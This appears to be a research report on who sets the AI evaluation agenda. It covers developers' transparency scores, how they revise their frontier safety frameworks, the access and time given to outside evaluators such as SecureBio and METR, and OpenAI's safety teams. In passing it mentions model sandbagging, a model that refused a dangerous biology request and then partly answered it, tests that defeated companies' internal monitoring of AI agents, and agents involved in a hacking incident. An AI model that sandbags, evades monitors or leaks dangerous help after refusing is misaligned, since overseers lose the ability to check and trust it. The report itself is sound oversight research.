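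Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but the comparison is skewed in favor of outsiders. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for the seven subjects, so each study was likely to score well on the subject it was found under. They included developers' reports regardless of what the reports covered, and gave them 0 on every subject left out.

This problem doesn't affect the trend over time, which comes from comparing release reports only with each other. These yearly averages are calculated from the paper's quarterly figures.

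| Year | Release reports | Sensitive content | Bias | Environmental costs | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

The overall average halved in three years. New companies that publish very little could explain part of the fall, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta reported on bias in some detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest. The average for bias is unsteady, though, and rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, higher than in any quarter of 2024, although only 11 models came out that quarter.

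Progress on the problem cannot explain the fall in environmental reporting, which continued through that same quarter. The environmental scores measure whether a company discloses its energy use and emissions, and companies had already shown that they could. Developers may still have lost interest in bias because they had made enough progress on it. The bias scores can't rule this out, because Reuel and colleagues graded how fully each source described its tests, not how much bias the tests found.

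Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that build models, because counts alone cannot show motive. One company interviewee said of bias that "it's something we downplay" in the current political climate, and that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies leave out environmental figures because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Others gave more innocent reasons, such as a lack of good tests and of staff to run them. The interviews show that at least some of the neglect is deliberate, but ten anonymous interviews cannot establish how common each reason is.

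Outside researchers can fill some of the gaps in developers' reporting, and have published detailed tests of bias, sensitive content and unequal performance. But they can't learn how much energy a company uses or how it treats data workers unless the company tells them, and only 8% of release reports mentioned those workers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* also records that OpenAI did not disclose its main sources of new human-made training data or the instructions it gave the people who produced the data.

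### Scores for safety frameworks

Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out biosecurity and other dangers that safety frameworks cover. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers did the initial scoring, two more checked it for consistency, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

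Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The standard was deliberately demanding, so a low score does not mean that a company is careless. But a framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would have scored 54%, so the companies could have promised a good deal more without inventing anything. (The scorers' organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this.)

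A few of the criteria bear directly on who sets the evaluation agenda.

| What a framework should promise | Scores |
|---|---|
| A search for previously unknown risks | Nine companies at 0%, the rest at 10% or less |
| Outside replication of capability tests | Anthropic highest at 50%, then OpenAI at 25% |
| Freedom for outside evaluators to report without interference | All twelve at 0% |
| Measures against loss of control over AI | Median 6% |

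OpenAI scored 25% on replication because its framework lets the company's leadership decide whether outsiders repeat its tests. OpenAI's earlier draft framework promised a dedicated programme to look for unknown risks. The 2025 version instead added the Research Categories, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. This made the list of questions longer, but Stelling and colleagues found no comparable promise to look for risks beyond it.

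These scores measure what companies promise in one type of document. A company can do more than it promises, as OpenAI does by using outside testers, or less, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. Rankings also depend on the criteria. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while another rating group, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

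Stelling and colleagues gave their top score to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which is now out of date. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had revised it to version 3.3 by late May. Stelling and colleagues also scored version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May as the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI decided to revise it.

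### How developers change their own thresholds

A safety framework's thresholds determine what a test result means, and the company that runs the test can rewrite them. Stelling and colleagues describe a case at xAI, whose draft framework set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity, and the final framework, published in August, no longer included them. xAI gave no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether the result led to the change.

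Google DeepMind also made a threshold less precise. Under version 2.0 of its framework, the threshold was AI speeding up AI research substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the pace of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 compares the pace with "historical rates" and gives no number, which makes it much harder for an outsider to argue that a model has passed the threshold.

OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, but it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The revision dropped the low and medium levels and allows the release of a model rated High if it has safeguards. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a model rated Critical if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper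 focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

Several companies now judge their models partly by what rivals do. The Frontier Model Forum defends this, arguing that a fixed threshold would hold back a careful company while less careful ones went ahead. This risks letting each company use a rival's lower standard to justify lowering its own.

Some revisions tighten the rules. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, it had lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, after finding that it had finished one round three days late and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Testing less often does not necessarily weaken oversight, because rushed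 tests can easily miss what a model can do.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped a commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had previously promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic (2026) argued that governments had not followed with strong rules and had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that some of the later safeguards, such as protecting a model from the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company alone. Semafor quotes an executive as saying that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

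Anthropic also said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. This is a strong practical argument for safety science, because a company must be able to interpret its release tests to keep a promise that depends on them.

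In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and to issue risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It will grade itself on the goals but does not treat them as binding. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions, and called the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments. Stelling and colleagues view the process more favorably because Anthropic at least explained its reasons at length, which Google DeepMind and xAI had not done.

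One threshold in the new policy is crossed when AI speeds up AI research enough to fit two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not the productivity of its researchers. On 5 November the nonprofit METR, which had studied the company's internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra said the threshold seemed to have been crossed already.

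Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The policy allows either basis. A judgement about future models is cautious because it lets the company act before the danger arises, but outsiders will find it very hard to check.

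METR's figure does not settle the matter either, because METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while Anthropic's threshold uses 2018 to 2024. METR's plausible range was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. McCandlish had already promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy, so we cannot be sure that METR's findings prompted the announcement.

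Under the old policy, crossing a threshold without the required safeguards would have obliged Anthropic to pause. It now has a choice.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer that keeps its thresholds fixed can still choose which model version's test results to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) documented this on Chatbot Arena, where a few companies could test many unreleased variants in private and publish only the best score. Meta's testing of Llama 4 variants was the extreme case. The ranking measures which answers people prefer, so the study is not evidence that any developer has selected safety results in the same way.

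*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological safety tests, notes that some reports give results only for models with their safeguards switched on. These models look less dangerous than they would if someone bypassed the safeguards. The standard would require a developer to name the exact version it tested, list the active safeguards, give the number of runs, and state which result would have changed its conclusion. It also calls for the developer to report how long reviewers had to interpret the results before release. A developer could do all this and still leave out a variant that it tested and dropped.

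Critics earlier worried about the tests themselves. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) argued that many safety benchmarks mostly tracked a model's general ability, so a company could present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. Since then, developers have published some safety metrics that get worse as models improve, such as OpenAI's results on catching GPT-6 Astra's sandbagging. The debate has moved towards what companies disclose about their tests and who checks those disclosures.

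### Catastrophic risks or everyday harms

Many laws for independent verification organisations concentrate on catastrophic risk. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that this focus is itself the developers' agenda. In their view, it puts questions that developers chose ahead of harms that are already common, and directs attention to the model when much of the harm depends on its use. The same model can draft emails or screen job applicants, and a test before release cannot show whether an employer's screening is fair. An evaluator could be formally independent of the developers and still spend all its time on the developers' questions.

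The argument for putting the gravest risks first is that learning from mistakes may not be possible with them. Stelling and colleagues point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer partly through the study of accidents, which doesn't work if the first accident is irreversible or global. Dangerous abilities may also appear before anyone has built safeguards. Everyday harms leave complaints, lawsuits and data, so researchers can study them after release and companies can correct them, although later corrections do little for an applicant who has already lost a job.

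The catastrophic agenda is only partly "developer-defined". Strauss and colleagues, who share the concern about everyday harms, trace it to existential-risk philosophy and name academics such as Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell among those who developed it. Developers decided which catastrophes to test for and where to set the thresholds. An agenda that suits developers can still be correct. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest, because two of the four work at Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems and would gain from a wider market.

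Judging by the scores, companies appear to choose differently between the two kinds of risk. Five companies appear in both the framework scores and the main table of social-impact scores by Reuel and colleagues.

| Company | Safety framework | Detail on social impacts (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 0.51 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0.74 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.18 |
| Google | 20% | 1.30 |
| Cohere | 8% | 1.00 |

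The two companies with the strongest frameworks reported the least about social impacts. Five companies are too few to prove a trade-off, and the social-impact averages cover several years, so Meta's depends heavily on its older models. But the table is evidence against the idea that some companies are more open than others about everything.

Catastrophic risks are not well covered either. The median framework scored 6% on measures against loss of control, which is among the gravest dangers on the list. Companies have done the most on dangers that already had a name and a quick test, which leaves out much of what both camps want studied.

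Taking control of the evaluation agenda away from developers would not automatically broaden it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) examines three joint tests run by government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models, while Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing but, as far as the published record shows, never ran a model itself. Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers, rather than verification organisations, to set the criteria for which risks deserve regulation, starting with how severe and reversible a harm is. On those criteria, many catastrophic risks would stay near the top of the agenda, and some everyday uses, such as screening job applicants, would join them.

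## Records of outside evaluations: time, access, money and publication

Outside evaluators can ask their own questions about a developer's model, but they can answer them only if the developer allows enough time and access. The contracts that set these terms are mostly private, though several evaluators now disclose the conditions they worked under, following a voluntary standard called AEF-1. These disclosures are some of the best evidence of how a developer's control affects a test.

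### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, produced the AEF-1 standard, and evaluators did much of the writing. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that tested GPT-6 Astra, co-developed it, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) lists it among the projects METR staff contributed to. The standard is about 19 pages and includes a checklist for the evaluator to fill in. SecureBio has published an account of how it follows the main rules.

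An evaluator should have enough access to do the job and enough time, which under the standard often means at least 20 business days. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will use, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. If its access is too limited to judge some aspect of the model, SecureBio says so in its public report.

The rules on conflicts of interest bar the developer from controlling the evaluator's organisation or finances and require the evaluator to disclose other ties. They do not prohibit payment. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs and takes no money from others, but it never accepts payment that depends on the results.

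AEF-1 also protects the evaluator's control over its analysis. SecureBio chooses its own methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own public report. The developer can read the report before publication and point out confidential business information.

SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and information that could help someone cause harm, but a developer has no authority to remove a result to hide it. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

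These rules cover money, access, interpretation and publication, but they do much less about the choice of what to evaluate. An evaluator following them decides how to test a model, but the developer still decides whom to invite and so, roughly, which dangers outsiders examine. The Frontier Model Forum describes outside assessments as a complement to a company's own, useful for confirming its claims, adding independent methods and supplying missing expertise. Evaluators invited to confirm a company's claims have little influence over which questions they study.

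AEF-1 cannot force developers to provide the access it recommends. If a developer offers too little time, the evaluator can decline the work, or accept it and disclose the shortfall.

### SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio accepted a short evaluation period and disclosed it. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with Astra before the release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ended up with four business days (six calendar days), a fifth of the 20 days that the standard describes as often necessary.

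Cutting an evaluation from 20 days to four can reduce the time left for new questions by more than four-fifths, because some of the work takes a fixed amount of time. If setting up the model, running the ready-made tests and checking the results takes three days, the time left to follow up anything surprising falls from 17 days to one.

SecureBio's earlier test of GPT-5.5 shows roughly what an evaluator can do in a short time. SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April 2026, a period with six weekdays. It ran four sets of biology questions, two sets of longer tasks in which the model used software tools, and a test of which requests the model refused. Three of its scientists also spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the model. The table compares this work with two questions that are harder to answer quickly. The last column is an estimate.

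| Question | Work involved | Possible in four business days? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model outscore experts on existing tests? | Running tests that SecureBio had already written | Yes |
| How does it respond to experts' unscripted questions? | About 22 hours of conversation | Yes |
| Could a determined user get round its safeguards? | Repeated attacks, each adapted to the last | Only a first look |
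| Does it help novices in a laboratory? | Eight weeks at the bench in the trial by Hong and colleagues | No |

SecureBio did not systematically test whether users could get round GPT-5.5's safeguards, so it reported that it was unsure how robust the safeguards were. It explained only that such attacks were not a focus of the assessment, and did not cite the time available for testing as a reason.

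In the same test, GPT-5.5 sometimes refused a dangerous request and then supplied part of the answer, often while proposing a supposedly safer alternative. SecureBio saw this in both sets of longer tasks and in the conversations, though nobody had planned to study it. Finding out how often it happens, why, and whether the partial answers are useful to anyone would be safety science, but an evaluator with a day left is unlikely to be able to do more than report the behaviour.

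OpenAI could probably have offered more time with Astra. A window of 20 business days ending the day before the release would have started on 6 August, and by 7 August the company had already run several days of internal cybersecurity tests on the model. But developers keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so results from an early version may not apply to the final one. An evaluator could address this by starting early and repeating the most important tests at the end.

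Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the short notice on the companies' bargaining power and argued that only a legal mandate would change it.

A short window also favours tests that already exist, so the evaluator effectively sets its agenda months earlier, when it decides which tests to build. It has a reason to build tests that finish quickly. This is selection by method, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation, and it can happen without a developer asking for it.

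### Levels of access

Time has limited use if the evaluator has the wrong version of the model. Researchers usually distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends the model requests and reads its answers, as a customer does. Grey-box access adds things customers do not get, such as the model's full written reasoning or a version with its protections switched off. With white-box access, the evaluator can examine the model's internal workings and retrain it.

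With deeper access, an evaluator is less likely to miss a dangerous ability that the model conceals or refuses to use, and less likely to mistake a lucky answer for a real ability.

SecureBio's reports show how much it can matter which version of a model evaluators receive. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off the external filters that block dangerous biology requests, but the model kept the refusals it had learned in training. It refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could draw few conclusions from the rest. For the next model, OpenAI also supplied a version without the learned refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task that tests whether a model can get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version intended for launch refused outright, while the version without learned refusals set a new record, although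 SecureBio judged that the method it found would be inconvenient in practice. With only the launch version, SecureBio would have learned that the model refuses this task, but not what it could do if someone got around the refusal.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with its filters off, so it could not judge how well the model would refuse dangerous requests in normal use. It tested Sol's safeguards only after OpenAI had released that model to a limited group of organisations. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk requests, compared with more than 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of the safe ones. To assess both abilities and safeguards before a release, an evaluator needs time with the model both with and without its safeguards.

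The risk of a leak is a good reason to limit access, especially because small nonprofits are easier targets than large technology companies. METR's *Updates* reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) argues for substantial but controlled access to models' internals, with layers of protection against dishonest insiders, cyberattacks and weak procedures. It adds that AI, unlike nuclear energy, has no widely accepted standards for providing such access safely.

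Security concerns are a better explanation for limits on the kind of access than for limits on time. Most of the risk comes from letting an outside organisation use an unprotected model at all. If a developer already trusts SecureBio with one for four days, sixteen more days add some risk, but less than it has already accepted. Launch dates and commercial secrecy are more likely reasons for such a short window.

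### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A long evaluation period does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, rather than testing a model awaiting release. According to METR's account, which uncutnews.ch republished in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic provided measurements from two stages of training, figures for the computing power used in each area, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones. METR also interviewed staff.

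The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives some details of METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of improvement had doubled. Since October 2025, scores on a combined measure of many tests had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and attributed most of it to AI. People still directed the research, but METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon play a larger part.

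On average, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. This is weak evidence because it comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, objecting to its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR also cited earlier research showing that people answer such questions inaccurately. The same objections apply here. The test scores are a much better basis for the headline estimate.

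The terms allowed Anthropic to redact anything that was not already public. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and tell readers whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

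One particularly important redaction concerned whether the acceleration would continue. METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop it, but thezvi noted that Anthropic had removed the analysis of several possible ones. Readers therefore cannot check the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, because instructions for accelerating AI research would worsen the danger that METR was studying. The case also shows a weakness in the rule that developers may protect trade secrets but may not hide unfavourable findings. Evidence about why a company is speeding up can be both, and outsiders cannot tell which was the reason for removing it. A second evaluator could read the full report in confidence and publish whether it agreed. This would be especially useful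 here because METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

Not all outside evaluations are heavily redacted. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. The subject probably made this easier, because describing the dangers of a company's AI agents reveals less to competitors than explaining what makes its research fast.

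METR may also have influenced the choice of question at Anthropic. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* objected that the company's February risk report overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the work. Three months after publishing the review, METR was inside the company investigating that acceleration. But Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote, in a statement that ETV Bharat carried, that the company had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. Both explanations could be true, and neither establishes who first proposed the question, but Anthropic had to agree to the study either way.

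### Free access, shared offices and job offers

METR does not depend on developers for its budget. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. In August 2026, METR said it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Many assessors are much smaller, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that this could leave them financially dependent on the companies they assess.

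Even an evaluator funded by donations needs developers to give it access to unreleased models. METR disclosed, as NPR reported, that working with such models and using companies' products for free encourage it to keep relations with the companies "cordial". It uses the free computing for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. It recently adopted a policy for weighing such ties against the skills it needs.

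Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 misses many conflicts of this sort. Its checklist asks whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper on industry influence in tech research, found real examples. In one, a member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, and METR still answered no on the checklist. Bak-Coleman links to METR's own disclosures for this, so METR seems to have volunteered more than the checklist required.

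The AEF-1 standard also bars control by the developer under evaluation, but Bak-Coleman reads it as allowing control by that developer's competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI research company, in 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded evaluator, a role with employee-like access. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it under the standard but could continue the work. The public announcements do not indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

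Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked in nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. That is a reason to allow the ties, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of a checklist. The forum could cover the missing employment ties by adding one question about jobs held in the past four years and another about pending job offers.

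None of this proves that a conflict of interest changed a result. METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic, including its conclusion in May that the evidence in the company's risk report did not adequately support the company's case. But the forensic experts in Murrie's experiment did not notice their own bias, so an evaluator's sincerity offers only limited reassurance.

Bak-Coleman lists evaluators' dependence on future access among the problems AEF-1 cannot solve. This dependence may affect what evaluators ask more than what they report. An evaluator that hides a bad finding risks its reputation, but if it never proposes a question because it expects the developer to reject it, no report or checklist will record the omission.

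Funders independent of the developers can also have an agenda. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, points out that many of the forum's members grew with funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in existential risk. Evaluators with such donors may be independent of developers but still prioritise catastrophic risks over everyday harms.

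### Who paid for FrontierMath

The disclosure rules address a problem that caused a dispute over FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. OpenAI had paid for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch did not disclose the funding until 20 December. That day, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above earlier models. Epoch later explained that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement until around then. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's role.

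Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some problems back to check. Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. The late disclosure still mattered because, for about six weeks, readers assumed that no developer had paid for FrontierMath or seen its problems in advance.

The episode is weak evidence about the mathematical ability of today's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but it also cites long-standing open problems that the model helped to solve. Biology and deception tests have no such outside confirmation, so keeping their questions secret matters more. SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on those with their scores on the rest. When it runs private tests for developers, it withholds the solutions and reports only overall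 scores, so that developers cannot train their models to pass particular tasks.

### Work outside release testing

METR's *Updates* page lists eight pieces of work published in 2026, up to early November, that examined a particular company's models, systems or reports. Pre-launch tests do not make up most of this work, which suggests that developers do not use outsiders only to prepare releases.

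| Type of work | Number | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before a model's release | 2 | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Review of a company's risk report | 4 | Anthropic |
| Attempt to defeat a company's internal monitoring of AI agents | 2 | Anthropic, OpenAI |

METR published its pilot study of four companies and its assessment of Anthropic's research speed separately. The count does not measure effort, and a review of a risk report can influence a later release. But each of the monitoring tests took three weeks, much longer than SecureBio had with Astra. In the test at OpenAI, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, found several new weaknesses.

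METR also investigated the hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, and says it examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. An incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong, so its question does not have to fit a launch schedule. METR's general policy is to accept free access from AI companies but no other payment. In July 2026 it published an outline of the questions such investigations should answer, the access they might require and how investigators should share the findings. Publishing the questions gives an evaluator some protection, because outsiders can see which ones a developer later prevents it from answering.

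METR is unusual, however, because it has money, a strong reputation and years of experience with the leading developers, so it can probably obtain better terms than most evaluators. Organisations that follow AEF-1 also chose to do so. An evaluator that signed a restrictive contract may have published nothing, and one that a developer never invited has no conditions to disclose. The public records therefore probably make outside evaluation look more open than it is. Evaluators may be especially keen to publicise bad treatment, which would bias the records in the other direction, but AEF-1's checklist covers the same information whether an evaluation went well or badly.

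The disclosures will be more useful for detecting agenda drift once they cover several years. SecureBio had six weekdays with GPT-5.5 in April and four business days with Astra before its September release. Two models are too few to establish a trend. If testing periods kept shrinking over the next ten releases while the list of dangers grew, outside evaluators would have less time for questions they had not prepared in advance.

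## Accounts and disputes from inside AI companies

Outside evaluators can describe only the work that developers let them do, so they have nothing to disclose about a study that a manager turned down or a researcher was afraid to propose. To learn about these studies, we depend on people who worked at the companies. They are usually reliable about what happened to them, such as a refused request, and less reliable about why, because they were rarely present when managers decided. The companies own most of the documents that could show why. Nearly all the detailed public testimony concerns OpenAI, so it is a poor guide to other developers.

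### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years, starting with an AI that could do alignment research about as well as a person. The work was almost purely safety science, and OpenAI described it as additional to its work on the safety of existing products. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

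Ten months later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had closed the team. In Goldman and Kahn's *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024), Leike describes disagreeing for a long time with OpenAI's leadership about the company's core priorities. Leike, who co-led the team, also wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

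Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team supported that account in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter and let teams ask for more in between. The sources said that senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for more, and that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

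Whether this broke the promise depends on how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team, and gave three possible readings.

| Reading of the pledge | Share due in the first year | Would 1–2% fall short? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each of four years | 20% | Yes |
| 5% in each of four years | 5% | Yes |
| 1–2% for three years, then the bulk in the fourth | 1–2% | No |

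The first reading would have given the team four times as much total computing power as the second. The third would excuse OpenAI, but it would be an odd way to support research that the company hoped to finish in four years.

In the announcement, OpenAI also promised the computing power to the problem of superintelligence and expected many teams to contribute, so work outside the Superalignment team could count. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the pledge more broadly, as at least 20% of computing resources for safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Under that wording, testing a model before launch could count too. OpenAI could therefore reach 20% while devoting very little computing power to the research for which it made the pledge.

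Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when the board fired Altman and then reinstated him after a staff revolt. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost its only advocate with enough influence to secure computing power. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If so, the board fight cannot have caused it, and ordinary competition for scarce chips is a more likely explanation.

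Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports that OpenAI said it was integrating the group more deeply into its research. Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, then set out an approach that emphasized testing models in development much more than theories about controlling future ones. They argued that evidence from real systems should guide the work.

This is unusually direct evidence of a move from safety science towards release evaluation, because it comes from the people who controlled the budget. It does not establish a lasting shift, because OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other teams, where some may have continued the same research. Determining how much of that research survived would require several years of budgets.

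### Changes in the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team was responsible for testing models for catastrophic risks before release. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set it up in 2023 and led it until July 2024, when OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning. The company called this a bigger role, but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that it looked less prominent.

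Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over as head of OpenAI's preparedness team, then left the post in spring 2025 to work on healthcare. OpenAI told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work, with oversight from the Safety Advisory Group (*Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*). The team still lacked a dedicated permanent head that December, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic as head in February 2026 (Tang, 2026, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*).

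The next change came within months, in July, when OpenAI put safety and research under one executive and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes a memo by Mark Chen, the chief research officer, who wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, but OpenAI denied this. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now lead the work on biology, cybersecurity and other risks, according to a correction to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). These staff report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The dispute is largely about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. Scandinaro moved to studying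 AI that improves itself.

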